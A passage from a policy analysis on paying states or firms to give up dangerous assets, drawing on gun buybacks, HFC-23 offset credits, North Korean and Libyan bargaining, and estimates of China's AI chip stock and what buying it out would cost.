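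If a state fears someone other than the payer, protection may work better than money. Bell's list of successes includes West Germany and South Korea, which ended their nuclear efforts under American pressure but had American troops stationed there. Few countries could expect an alliance in exchange for their AI, though, and a payer can't credibly offer protection to a state that fears the payer. Rivals such as the United States and China would probably both have to accept limits, which would be closer to arms control than to payment.

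Security assistance mostly avoids this problem because the holder keeps the asset. Purchases are more likely to succeed when the holder can spare what it is selling, such as chips that its military doesn't depend on.

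## Does paying for disposal lead to more being made?

Even a deal that both sides keep can backfire through moral hazard. People who expect a payer to buy up a dangerous asset may acquire or make more of it to sell.

### A chip bought to be sold back

Suppose a chip costs 30 and would be worth 25 to its owner, 15 before a certain date and 10 after it, so nobody buys one. If a government promises to pay 20 on that date for every chip handed in, a buyer gets 15 from using the chip and 20 from selling it, which together exceed the chip's cost. The government then pays 20 to destroy a chip that would not have existed without its offer and that was in use until then.

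The size of the promised price matters a lot.

| Promised price | Does a current owner sell? | A new buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15 + 10 − 30 = −5 |
| 12 | Yes, since 12 is more than 10 | 15 + 12 − 30 = −3 |
| 20 | Yes | 15 + 20 − 30 = 5 |

Any price between 10 and 15 clears out old chips without attracting new buyers. But a chip is worth different amounts to different buyers, and the payer can't see how much. For someone who values it at 18 before the date and 11 after it, a chip is almost worth buying already, and any price above 12 would make it so. Some current owners will value their chips at far more than 12 and refuse to sell at that price. To get every chip, the payer has to offer enough to satisfy the owner who values one most, and that price is likely to attract new buyers too.

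Repeating the buyback makes the problem worse. If the government holds it every period, a chip bought for 30 and sold back for 20 costs 10 to own for one period and brings in 15, so people keep buying. *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?* (Mullin 2001) makes this argument about firearms. Repeated buybacks may permanently lower the cost of owning a gun, and owners may spend the proceeds on newer ones.

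Sellers can respond as well. *Gun Buybacks and Firm Behavior* (Goering, 2011) models a monopolist gun maker that expects a buyback. If the firm can credibly commit itself to its current buyers, it later makes enough new guns to replace all those the government destroys. If it can't, the buyback reduces the later stock by only half the number collected. No chip maker is a monopolist, but Nvidia is dominant enough for the result to be worrying. Limited factory capacity would slow this response for a while.

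Colombia tested a promise of this kind by accident. In May 2014, negotiators for the government and the FARC guerrillas announced that farmers who grew coca, the raw material of cocaine, would receive support for switching to legal crops once the two sides had signed a peace agreement. They signed at the end of 2016, so farmers had two and a half years to plant coca and qualify. By UN estimates, the area under coca grew from about 48,000 hectares in 2013 to about 171,000 in 2017. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (2020) attributes the surge to the announcement, based on a comparison of places where coca was cheaper or more expensive to grow. The announcement probably doesn't explain all of it. Colombia stopped spraying coca fields from the air in 2015, which would also have favored the places best suited to coca.

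### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas that traps about 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty signed in 1997, rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Each credit stood for one ton of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

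River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, written by a campaign group, puts the value of the credits for burning a ton of the waste gas at around $140,000, or 70 times the cost of burning it. The rules credited up to three tons of waste for every 100 tons of refrigerant, so each ton of refrigerant could bring in up to $4,200 in credits. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) puts the profit from the credits at up to five times the profit from selling the refrigerant.

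According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 19 projects received more than 540 million credits, about a third of all the credits the scheme issued. At $12 each, the price implied by the campaign group's figure, the credits would have been worth about $6.5 billion, while burning the gas would have cost roughly $90 million.

The scheme's designers had foreseen the problem. Only factories already running in the early 2000s could take part, and each could earn credits only up to its earlier level of output. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, says these safeguards were mainly meant to establish a realistic baseline. But a limit on credited output also gives factories a reason to produce up to that limit. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used monitoring data from the registered projects and found that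 factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their total refrigerant output seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. The campaign group EIA (2010) adds that several factories made just the amount eligible for credits each year, though their output had previously been lower or more variable.

The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the scheme. Carbon Pulse describes a later analysis which found that some factories had increased production while the baseline was being set and so earned too many credits, while others made emission cuts that earned none. The two effects may have cancelled out. If so, the scheme did little harm to the climate, but Schneider's finding about incentives still holds, and the buyers paid many times what the work cost.

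The evidence from Russia is stronger. Projects there earned credits under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for industrialised countries. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines three that destroyed HFC-23 or sulfur hexafluoride, an even more potent gas. In 2011 the projects dropped safeguards from their official documents and raised their waste output to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of the main product did not rise to match. Extra waste without extra product is hard to explain except by the credits, since higher demand would have raised output of both. Kollmuss said that the researchers could not prove fraud, and The Daily Star's *Carbon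 credits like 'printing money'* quotes a Russian carbon specialist who rejected their finding.

Host governments had some reason to prevent false credits, because each credit came out of their country's own emissions allowance. But Russia had a huge surplus of allowances left over from the collapse of Soviet industry, so it lost very little by issuing false credits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that about three-quarters of the credits issued under the scheme probably did not represent additional cuts.

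The rules changed slowly. After a campaign group petitioned the CDM's board, the board suspended the crediting method for HFC-23 in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch 2011). A revised method cut the credited waste from three tons to one per 100 tons of refrigerant, closer to the stricter benchmark Schneider had proposed. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. By then credit prices had collapsed, and factories not legally required to burn the gas had little reason to keep their incinerators running. In 2016 India ordered its producers to burn it at their own expense. China and India reported that they had almost eliminated their emissions, but atmospheric measurements showed record global emissions of HFC-23 in 2018.

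### Whose record sets the baseline?

A payer that rewards cuts in output needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the holder's own past output. The holder then has a reason to produce more while the payer is measuring. Suppose the payer offers p a year, for T years, for each unit below the baseline. Making one extra unit in the measuring year costs the holder m and earns pT later. With p = 2 and T = 7, inflating the baseline is profitable if m is less than 14.

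A data center operator could easily inflate its baseline. If a payer offered money for each chip-hour below last year's use, an operator who expected the offer could run idle chips on pointless work for a year beforehand, paying only for the electricity. Baselines built from outside evidence, such as sales records or the average for similar firms, are harder to inflate but less accurate for any one operator, so the payer will overpay some and fail to attract others.

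### Guns in Baltimore and Australia

Baltimore held the first American city gun buyback in 1974, paying $50 for any gun and collecting about 13,500. When the police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, the agency responsible refused, because people could buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police. FEE, a libertarian outlet, reports that some sellers went further and sold homemade pipe guns to a buyback in Missouri.

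In their economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok explain why a local buyback is likely to fail even without tricks. In their example, an old gun sells for $84 in Washington, D.C., and dealers can bring in almost any number at that price because the country has so many. A buyback therefore draws more guns into the city without raising the price, so residents have no reason to own fewer. According to an analysis in Small Wars Journal, weapons buybacks in Afghanistan were also likely to fail unless troops stopped new weapons from entering the area.

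Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2025), in *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?*, compared changes in cities that held gun buybacks with changes in cities that held none. They ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall in gun crime of more than 1.2 percent in the year after a buyback, and found no effect on gun deaths. In a working version of the paper, they reported that gun crime rose by about 7 percent in the first two months, but a stricter statistical test could not distinguish that rise from chance.

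These buybacks were tiny. The researchers identified 339 of them between 1991 and 2015, and the median one collected 157 guns, or four for every 10,000 county residents. The United States has 1.2 guns per person, so that is about one gun in 3,000. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, points out that real effects could go unnoticed at this scale. Moral hazard could go unnoticed too, since sales this small could hardly have changed how many guns Americans bought.

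Australia's buyback was far larger, and it was compulsory. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, ministers took 12 days to agree on a ban on self-loading rifles and pump shotguns. Owners had to hand over the banned guns for compensation. Between October 1996 and September 1997, the government collected more than 640,000 guns, about a fifth of those in private hands, for about $230 million. Nobody could legally buy a banned rifle to sell it to the government. Australia also had no gun makers and imported only about 30,000 guns a year, so replacing the destroyed guns at that rate would have taken about two decades.

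Researchers still dispute whether Australia's gun buyback saved lives. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared states that gave up more guns with states that gave up fewer. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent, with a similar but less certain fall in gun homicides. Chapman and colleagues replied in 2016 that the same method also showed falls in deaths unrelated to guns, which suggests that something other than the buyback was involved. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that compared Australia with a weighted mix of other countries and found fewer homicides but no significant change in suicides.

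Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, so the effects of that year's reforms are hard to establish. Researchers quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018) give more credit to changes in gun laws in 1991. Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, acknowledge the earlier decline but find the evidence strongest for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. Their reading seems fair, but it covers the ban and the buyback together, and studies cannot easily separate the two.

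By 2025 Australians owned about four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, although the population had grown by about half. That December attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach, and the government passed laws for another buyback. According to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026), New South Wales announced in August that it would pay licensed owners up to 1,000 Australian dollars per gun from November, and up to 10,000 for more valuable ones from early 2027. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports 1,949 guns handed in and applications to surrender 8,946 more. By Mullin's argument, publishing prices months ahead is risky, but the risk is probably modest here, since buyers need a licence and "up to" suggests that the payment depends on the gun's value.

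### The missiles in Afghanistan

In the 1980s the CIA gave Afghan rebels shoulder-fired Stinger missiles to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and after the war it tried to buy back the unused ones. The online magazine Slate reports that the CIA set aside $65 million for the buyback, which began in 1993, about twice what the original 1,000 missiles had cost. The CIA offered at least $100,000 and possibly $200,000 per missile, so the money would have covered between 325 and 650 of them.

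Nobody in Afghanistan could make a Stinger, so the offer could not increase the supply. Instead, it drove up the black-market price. The size of the increase is uncertain because accounts of the earlier price differ. In early 1992, dealers in a Pakistani border town told a reporter that Stingers had regularly sold for about $80,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*. Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing* gives a price of $65,000 in the early 1990s and $120,000 after the September 11 attacks, when American forces resumed buying. It also reports that more than 200 were still missing.

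Owners who waited therefore earned more than those who sold early. The political scientist Alan Kuperman pointed out to Slate that sellers could also spend the money on cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons. A former intelligence officer called the program an abysmal failure, which may be too harsh, because a terrorist group that wanted a Stinger had to outbid the CIA, and the missiles' batteries decayed while their owners held out. But the buyback left an unknown number of missiles with the owners who were least willing to sell.

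### Four remedies and what they cost

A payer can limit its offer to assets that the holder already had on a cut-off date before the announcement. In the chip example, the government would then pay nothing for a chip bought after the announcement, so buying one is again a loss. For chips, the rule needs purchase records, which smuggled chips often lack, so a payer that insists on them excludes some of the chips it most wants. The rule also excludes the newest hardware. At the recent growth rate of chip supply, a cut-off one year back would miss about 60 percent of the compute in use.

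For model releases, paying only for models trained before a cut-off date stops developers from training a model just to be paid to keep it private. But proving that the weights existed by that date requires training logs or a digital fingerprint that the developer gave to a third party at the time. A developer can also turn one model into dozens of slight variants within days, so the payer should count training runs rather than models.

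Another protection is to pay only once. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) note that gun buybacks usually last weeks or months, partly because of the incentives a longer program would create. But a promise to pay only once is hard to believe. Australia followed its 1996 program with a handgun buyback in 2003 and is now running a third. A payer worried about AI would be under even more pressure to pay again, since chips grow obsolete and developers release new models every few months. A single payment also conflicts with the yearly payments that a nervous state is likely to want. The payer could reconcile the two by paying one holder every year to stay under a fixed ceiling and refusing to pay for anything the holder adds.

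Closing off the supply worked well in Australia, and a city can do a little of it. Boston's 2006 buyback, for instance, accepted only handguns and required sellers to prove that they lived in the city. A chip buyback would need to be combined with export controls so that the holder can't spend the proceeds on replacements. Chip makers would lose sales, and governments would have to pay to catch smugglers. Every country that makes advanced chips would also have to cooperate, or the holder will buy from one that refuses. Nobody can close the supply of models in this way while rival developers are free to publish theirs, so paying one developer to withhold a model would leave replacements available, as buying old guns did in Washington.

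The last remedy is to pay for closing a whole activity rather than for each unit destroyed. The Multilateral Fund did this when it tied payments for ending CFC production to a falling ceiling on a whole industry. For HFC-23, buyers could have paid for the incinerators and their running costs in return for a law against releasing the gas. With chips, the payer would buy a limit on the holder's total compute, so the holder would gain nothing by acquiring extra chips to sell. But the payer would have to know about all of the holder's sites and would pay for some that would have closed anyway. It would also need a cut-off date, or investors might build data centers to be paid to shut them.

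With models, the payer could fund a developer to keep all its weights private for several years, perhaps by covering the income it would lose. Paying for each dangerous capability removed from a model would repeat the mistake made with HFC-23, because a developer could cheaply train a capability into a model and then charge to remove it.

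## Does paying invite threats?

A developer could commit extortion by threatening to publish a dangerous model unless a government pays, even if that government has offered nothing. Moral hazard starts with a payer's offer and requires no threat, as when people sold homemade pipe guns to a buyback in Missouri.

A demand for compensation can sound like extortion, since both amount to "pay us or we'll do it." They differ in what the holder would do if there were no payer. Suppose the holder would earn g by going ahead without being paid to stop. If g is positive, the holder has its own reason to go ahead, and g is roughly the fair price of stopping. If g is zero or negative, its only reason to go ahead is to get paid. A demand for much more than g is partly compensation and partly extortion.

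In a hold-up, one side of a deal refuses to do its part until it gets better terms, knowing that the other has already spent money or made plans. Hold-ups are hard to judge from outside because the side that stops cooperating usually says the other broke its promises first.

### Missiles and an empty tunnel

In June 1998 North Korea admitted that it exported missiles and said the United States should compensate it for its losses if Washington wanted the exports to stop, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (2000). At talks in July 2000 North Korea again asked for $1 billion a year. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, refused to pay cash "for stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place," as Wagner reports in *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume*. Instead, he offered to move step by step toward normal economic relations.

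The State Department estimated that North Korea had earned nearly $1 billion from missiles over the previous decade, or about $100 million a year. So about a tenth of the demand would have replaced lost income, and the rest was payment for the threat. Einhorn's principle is less clear-cut than it sounds, because no treaty forbade North Korea to sell missiles, and $100 million a year might have been a reasonable price for ending the trade. The exports continued after the cash demand was refused, but so did the talks. By the end of the Clinton administration, negotiators were reportedly close to a deal in which North Korea would stop exporting in return for compensation other than money, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush's Deferral of Missile Negotiations With North Korea* (2001). President Bush put the talks on hold in March 2001.

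In late 1998, North Korea also asked for $300 million to let American officials into a tunnel at Kumchang-ri, where they suspected it was hiding a nuclear plant. In March 1999 it accepted an American project to improve its potato harvest instead. The United States insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian, but Manyin (2005), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, describes a pledge of more than 500,000 tons that year as a quid pro quo for access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* values the food that followed at about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first asked for.

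The true price was probably lower, because North Korea had a famine and would have received some of the food anyway. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* shows American food donations rising from 500,000 tons in 1998 to 600,000 in 1999. At about $320 a ton, the average value in Manyin's figures, the extra 100,000 tons were worth $32 million.

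Fourteen American experts visited in May 1999 and found only empty tunnels, though skeptics pointed out that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. A second team found the site unchanged a year later. The first visit helped persuade Congress to keep funding the fuel oil that the United States owed under the Agreed Framework. But digging a suspicious tunnel is fairly cheap, and Benjamin Gilman, a Republican committee chairman, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the arrangement could encourage North Korea to "extort future concessions." In fact, no series of paid tunnel visits followed, and American food aid fell to 265,000 tons in 2000. North Korea did, however, demand food before it would join several rounds of security talks in those years, and Manyin finds that these payments got it to attend but changed its behavior little.

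### Uranium that stayed behind

In November 2009, six years after it agreed to disarm, Libya refused to release the last of its highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in spent reactor fuel, and the Russian plane sent to collect it left Tripoli empty. The fuel stayed in seven casks at the Tajoura nuclear site, where American experts had seen a single armed guard. The American embassy warned that the casks would start to leak within three months, according to The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010).

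*Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S.* (2009), an embassy cable, reports that Saif al-Islam Qaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, told the ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with waiting for the rewards of disarming. He complained that Libya could not buy American weapons, that it had to pay for destroying its own chemical weapons, and that his father had been humiliated in New York over where he could pitch his tent. The ambassador answered that Libya's own bureaucracy had caused many of the delays. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then phoned the Libyan foreign minister with a general statement of commitment, and the uranium left on 21 December. Libya's bargaining position was weak, since any leak would have been just outside its own capital.

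In December 2010, Belarus agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium in exchange for low-enriched fuel. It reportedly had about 230 kilograms, and 85 kilograms had left the country that November. In August 2011, the United States sanctioned four firms linked to President Alexander Lukashenko in response to his arrests of political opponents. Belarus suspended the exchange within days, and Pomper (2011), in *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table*, reports that it would resume only once the sanctions were gone. Lifting the sanctions would have taught other governments that a stock of uranium protects them from sanctions. Refusing left the uranium in Belarus, but Belarus also stood to lose an invitation to the 2012 nuclear summit. According to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus Agrees to Give Up HEU Stockpile*, South Korea had promised to invite it only if it completed the removal.

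### Ecuador's offer

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half the revenue it expected to lose. A United Nations trust fund would hold the money, and Ecuador would have to return all of it if a later government drilled, according to WhoWhatWhy's *Paid Not to Drill?*. By the time President Rafael Correa ended the offer in August 2013, the fund had received only $13 million (Watts 2013).

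By the test above, Ecuador was demanding compensation, since it owned the oil and would have profited from drilling. Correa said his country wasn't asking for charity, but critics quoted by the campaign group Amazon Watch said he seemed to be holding the park hostage, which put donors off. The political science blog Duck of Minerva suggests there was a commitment problem, because Correa could not stop a future government from drilling. The refund clause was meant to solve this, but a government that had spent the money on social programs might not have repaid it.

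Donors also had a reason to wait for one another, since everyone would benefit from the protected forest whether they paid or not. They probably worried about precedent too, because many other countries have oil or coal under land worth protecting. Ecuador started pumping the oil in 2016. In 2023 about 59 percent of its voters chose to stop, without any offer of payment.

### A rule for deciding

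Suppose a claimant demands a price P. If the payer refuses, there is a chance q that the claimant carries out the threat and causes damage D. If the payer agrees, the payment attracts m further claimants, and the payer ends up paying each of them the same price. Paying is then worthwhile when

P(1 + m) < qD.

With P = 1, q = 0.2 and D = 20, the right side is 4, so paying makes sense only if m is below 3. If the threat is half as likely to be real, m has to be below 1.

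The rule assumes that payment removes the threat, but a claimant might still cause the harm after taking the money. If payment lowers the chance of harm by only 0.1, it prevents 0.1 × 20 = 2 in expected damage, and m again has to be below 1. A claimant who comes back for another payment should also count toward m.

Paying new claimants attracts others, too. If each payment brings in r new claimants, and all of them are paid, the total number of new claimants per original payment, m, is r + r² + r³ and so on, which equals r / (1 − r) when r is below 1. For m to stay below 3, r must be below 0.75. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

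The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from kidnapping. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. If we loosely treat these figures as r, m is between 1.8 and 6.7, and the payer in the example should pay at the low end and refuse at the high end. For the longer period from 1978 to 2013, the estimates were lower, at 26 to 57 percent.

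Others doubt that refusing to pay does much good. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, found the evidence that a no-concessions policy deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing." Refusing can also lead to hostages' deaths. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 16 French hostage deaths, 12 of them after France began taking a harder line in 2010, though some of those hostages died in rescue attempts. Far fewer governments have dangerous AI than there are potential kidnappers, which should keep m lower, but a government can also ask for much more.

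### When giving in is sensible

The usual argument against paying is about reputation. A chain store facing a new competitor in one town may start a price war at a loss because competitors in other towns are watching. If those competitors don't know whether the store can afford price wars, even a weak store gains by looking tough, and giving in shows that it is weak.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that this reasoning fails when fighting uses up the resources needed to deter the next challenger. Suppose a strong state can win a prize of 1.5 from each of two challengers, and each fight costs it 1. After one fight, though, it is so weak that it would win only 0.75 from a second. If it fights the first challenger, the second challenges too, knowing that another fight would cost the state more than it would win. The state ends up with 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

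If the state gives in to the first challenger instead, it can still fight the second. Suppose the second challenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the state is strong. It would lose 1.5 by yielding and an average of 0.8 × (1.5 + 1) = 2 by challenging, so it yields and the state keeps 1.5. Since a strong state would give in to the first challenger here, a weak one can do the same without revealing its weakness.

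Treisman illustrates this with Britain, which backed down in several disputes with the United States around 1900 while it was fighting in South Africa. Britain's retreat over Venezuela in 1896 did not embolden France, which gave way to Britain in Sudan two years later. Spain fought almost every challenge in the seventeenth century to protect its reputation, and the cost helped provoke revolts at home. Treisman does not present these cases as tests of the theory, and cases that fit the opposite view would be easy to find.

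The argument gives limited support to paying off an AI developer, because refusing to pay a lab doesn't wear out a rich government the way a war does. It might apply to a small country whose few security engineers could cope with one wave of attacks but not two. Treisman's point about reputation applies more widely. If almost any sensible government would have made a payment, others learn little from it. Nobody learned from Clinton's phone call that the United States would pay cash, but they would have learned a good deal if it had paid $1 billion a year for a business worth a tenth of that.

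### A lab threatens to publish

Suppose a lab announces that it will publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking unless a government pays it. Many developers publish their models to win users. They would almost certainly go ahead without payment, so a payment would compensate them for lost business.

The threat is much less credible from a lab that would otherwise keep its model private. Publishing would give away its most valuable asset, and it would probably face lawsuits and the anger of its own government. Nobody can take back published weights, so the lab would also lose its leverage once it published. It might still publish, perhaps starting with a weaker model, to make its next threat more believable. A hostile state is more worrying because it doesn't need the revenue and might welcome the damage. But a state that wants the damage may publish even after being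 paid, in which case the rule favors refusing.

The damage also depends on how soon someone else would publish a similar model. Suppose a release would cause harm of 100 a month until a rival catches up, the chance of release is 0.2, and the lab wants 50. If the rival would take a year, D is 1,200 and paying makes sense if m is below 3.8. If it would take three months, D is 300 and m has to be below 0.2. Since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months, and perhaps ten or twenty developers could make a similar announcement, a payer should usually refuse.

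### Blunting the threat

A payer could offer support to any developer that meets published conditions. Threats would then get a lab nothing it couldn't get by applying. The Multilateral Fund worked this way. But the payer would also support developers who would have behaved well anyway, and it would again need a cut-off date.

Fixed prices help for a similar reason. If the price depends on the developer's costs, a scarier model doesn't earn more. The price should also be lower than the cost of creating the threat, which would have ruled out paying much for access to a tunnel. Staying below that cost is difficult with AI, because fine-tuning an existing open-weight model to be more dangerous can be very cheap. And a government facing an unusually frightening threat will be tempted to pay more than its fixed price.

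Governments that pay jointly can keep a claimant from turning to whichever of them demands the least. American attempts to attach conditions to food aid for North Korea had little effect while China and South Korea sent food with almost no monitoring. But Ecuador's offer shows that joint payers may wait for one another until nobody pays, so they would have to commit their shares in advance.

These measures do little about hold-ups. To guard against them, the payer can release money only on delivery, as in the Russian uranium deal, and keep its own promises on schedule. The agreement could also state that unrelated sanctions don't suspend it, though Belarus might have ignored such a clause.

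A government can also spend the money on defense, for example by fixing the software the model could attack. This lowers D for every claimant, and nobody can collect the money by making another threat.

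## Could AI chips be bought back or converted?

AI chips look like the best candidates for a buyback because a payer can count them and a seller can't keep a copy. But a buyback would be difficult because there are so many chips and factories keep making more.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's January 2026 tally of more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e) included only partial sales for the last quarter of 2025. With fuller data, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips can take months to get from the seller to a working data center.

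Google alone owned about 5 million AI chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the total, or about a million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to count everything.

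| How China gets its compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting in data centers abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A buyback from Chinese holders can't include the rented chips, because foreign companies own them, many in Southeast Asia. Governments that regulate those companies could forbid the rentals without buying the chips. Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply.

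### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to produce a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China starts with chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were diverted, about half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

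The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers that reporters have found on the black market inside China by the number of chips each probably sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000.

The two medians are fairly close, but their ranges are very wide, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Customs records offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap was all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e on this route alone.

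### What a buyout would cost

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. Chinese universities and research institutes paid almost the same, buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates smuggling networks. At $31,000 each, buying the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled units would cost about $20 billion, more than twice what the Pentagon spent on Nunn-Lugar in two decades. Because estimates of smuggling are uncertain, the cost could range from $9 billion to $50 billion. Buying all 2 million units in China would cost about $62 billion.

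Newer chips make compute cheaper than that. Nvidia's B200 costs about $37,000 and can do as many operations as 2.5 H100s, or $14,600 per H100e. Compute has cost far more on the black market. CNAS (2025) cites an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip.

| Price per H100e | Basis | 660,000 smuggled units | All 2 million in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,600 | New B200 chips | $10 billion | $29 billion |
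| $17,700 | Supermicro servers at the maker's price | $12 billion | $35 billion |
| $31,000 | H100s in 2025 | $20 billion | $62 billion |
| $50,000 | Black-market H100 servers in 2024 | $33 billion | $100 billion |

Stocks have also grown since the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would take the total to about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026. If China has kept its share of about a tenth, it now has about 5 million, which would cost $73 billion at the B200 price or $155 billion at $31,000 each. These figures are probably too high because Chinese firms' share has been falling.

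The price of a buyout depends on whether the owner can replace the chips. An owner who can easily buy replacements should accept slightly more than the price of a new chip, but will then probably buy one. An owner who can't will want the income the chips would have earned. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it paid roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. Some of that covered electricity, buildings and staff. If the owner keeps half as profit and the chip has three good years left, it is worth $22,500, and more if rents rise, as they did by about 30 percent in early 2026. Buyouts therefore cost more when they would actually reduce the owner's compute.

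### One mid-sized owner

A smaller deal might involve Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found about 86,000 chips. Buying those at that price would cost $2.9 billion and remove roughly 190,000 H100e, if the mix of chip models is the one Epoch AI assumes for the others.

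The 50,000 chips that Nvidia didn't find are more worrying than the rest. Reporters suspect that they went to China, although nobody has proved it and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. A buyout couldn't include them because Megaspeed no longer has them. The remaining chips may be doing ordinary commercial work, and if the payer bought them, the customers would soon move to other cloud companies. Nvidia could limit the danger more cheaply by refusing to sell Megaspeed more chips until Megaspeed had accounted for the missing ones.

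### Why the existing stock is the wrong target

If recent growth continues, the world will add about 32 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute in 2026, or more than 600,000 a week. The entire smuggled stock, which would cost $20 billion to buy, equals about one week of that supply. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

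China can't legally buy most of that output, so a better measure is how many chips reach it. Huawei produced about 530,000 H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and smugglers brought in about 480,000. Even if neither source grew and China imported no chips legally, it could replace 2 million units in two years.

Huawei's chips are a weak replacement for Nvidia's for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. But a buyback could help Huawei, because it would leave sellers with cash and no Nvidia chips. A Huawei Ascend 910C costs about $20,000 and counts as roughly 0.77 of an H100, so a seller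 who received $31,000 for one H100 could buy Ascends equivalent to about 1.2 H100s.

Falling prices also favor the seller. AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so an owner who sold one H100e for $14,600 and waited a year could buy 1.3 H100e for the same money. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, so buying a three-year-old chip takes away only two or three years of use. Smuggled chips may not last that long. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, though it is unclear how well other engineers can.

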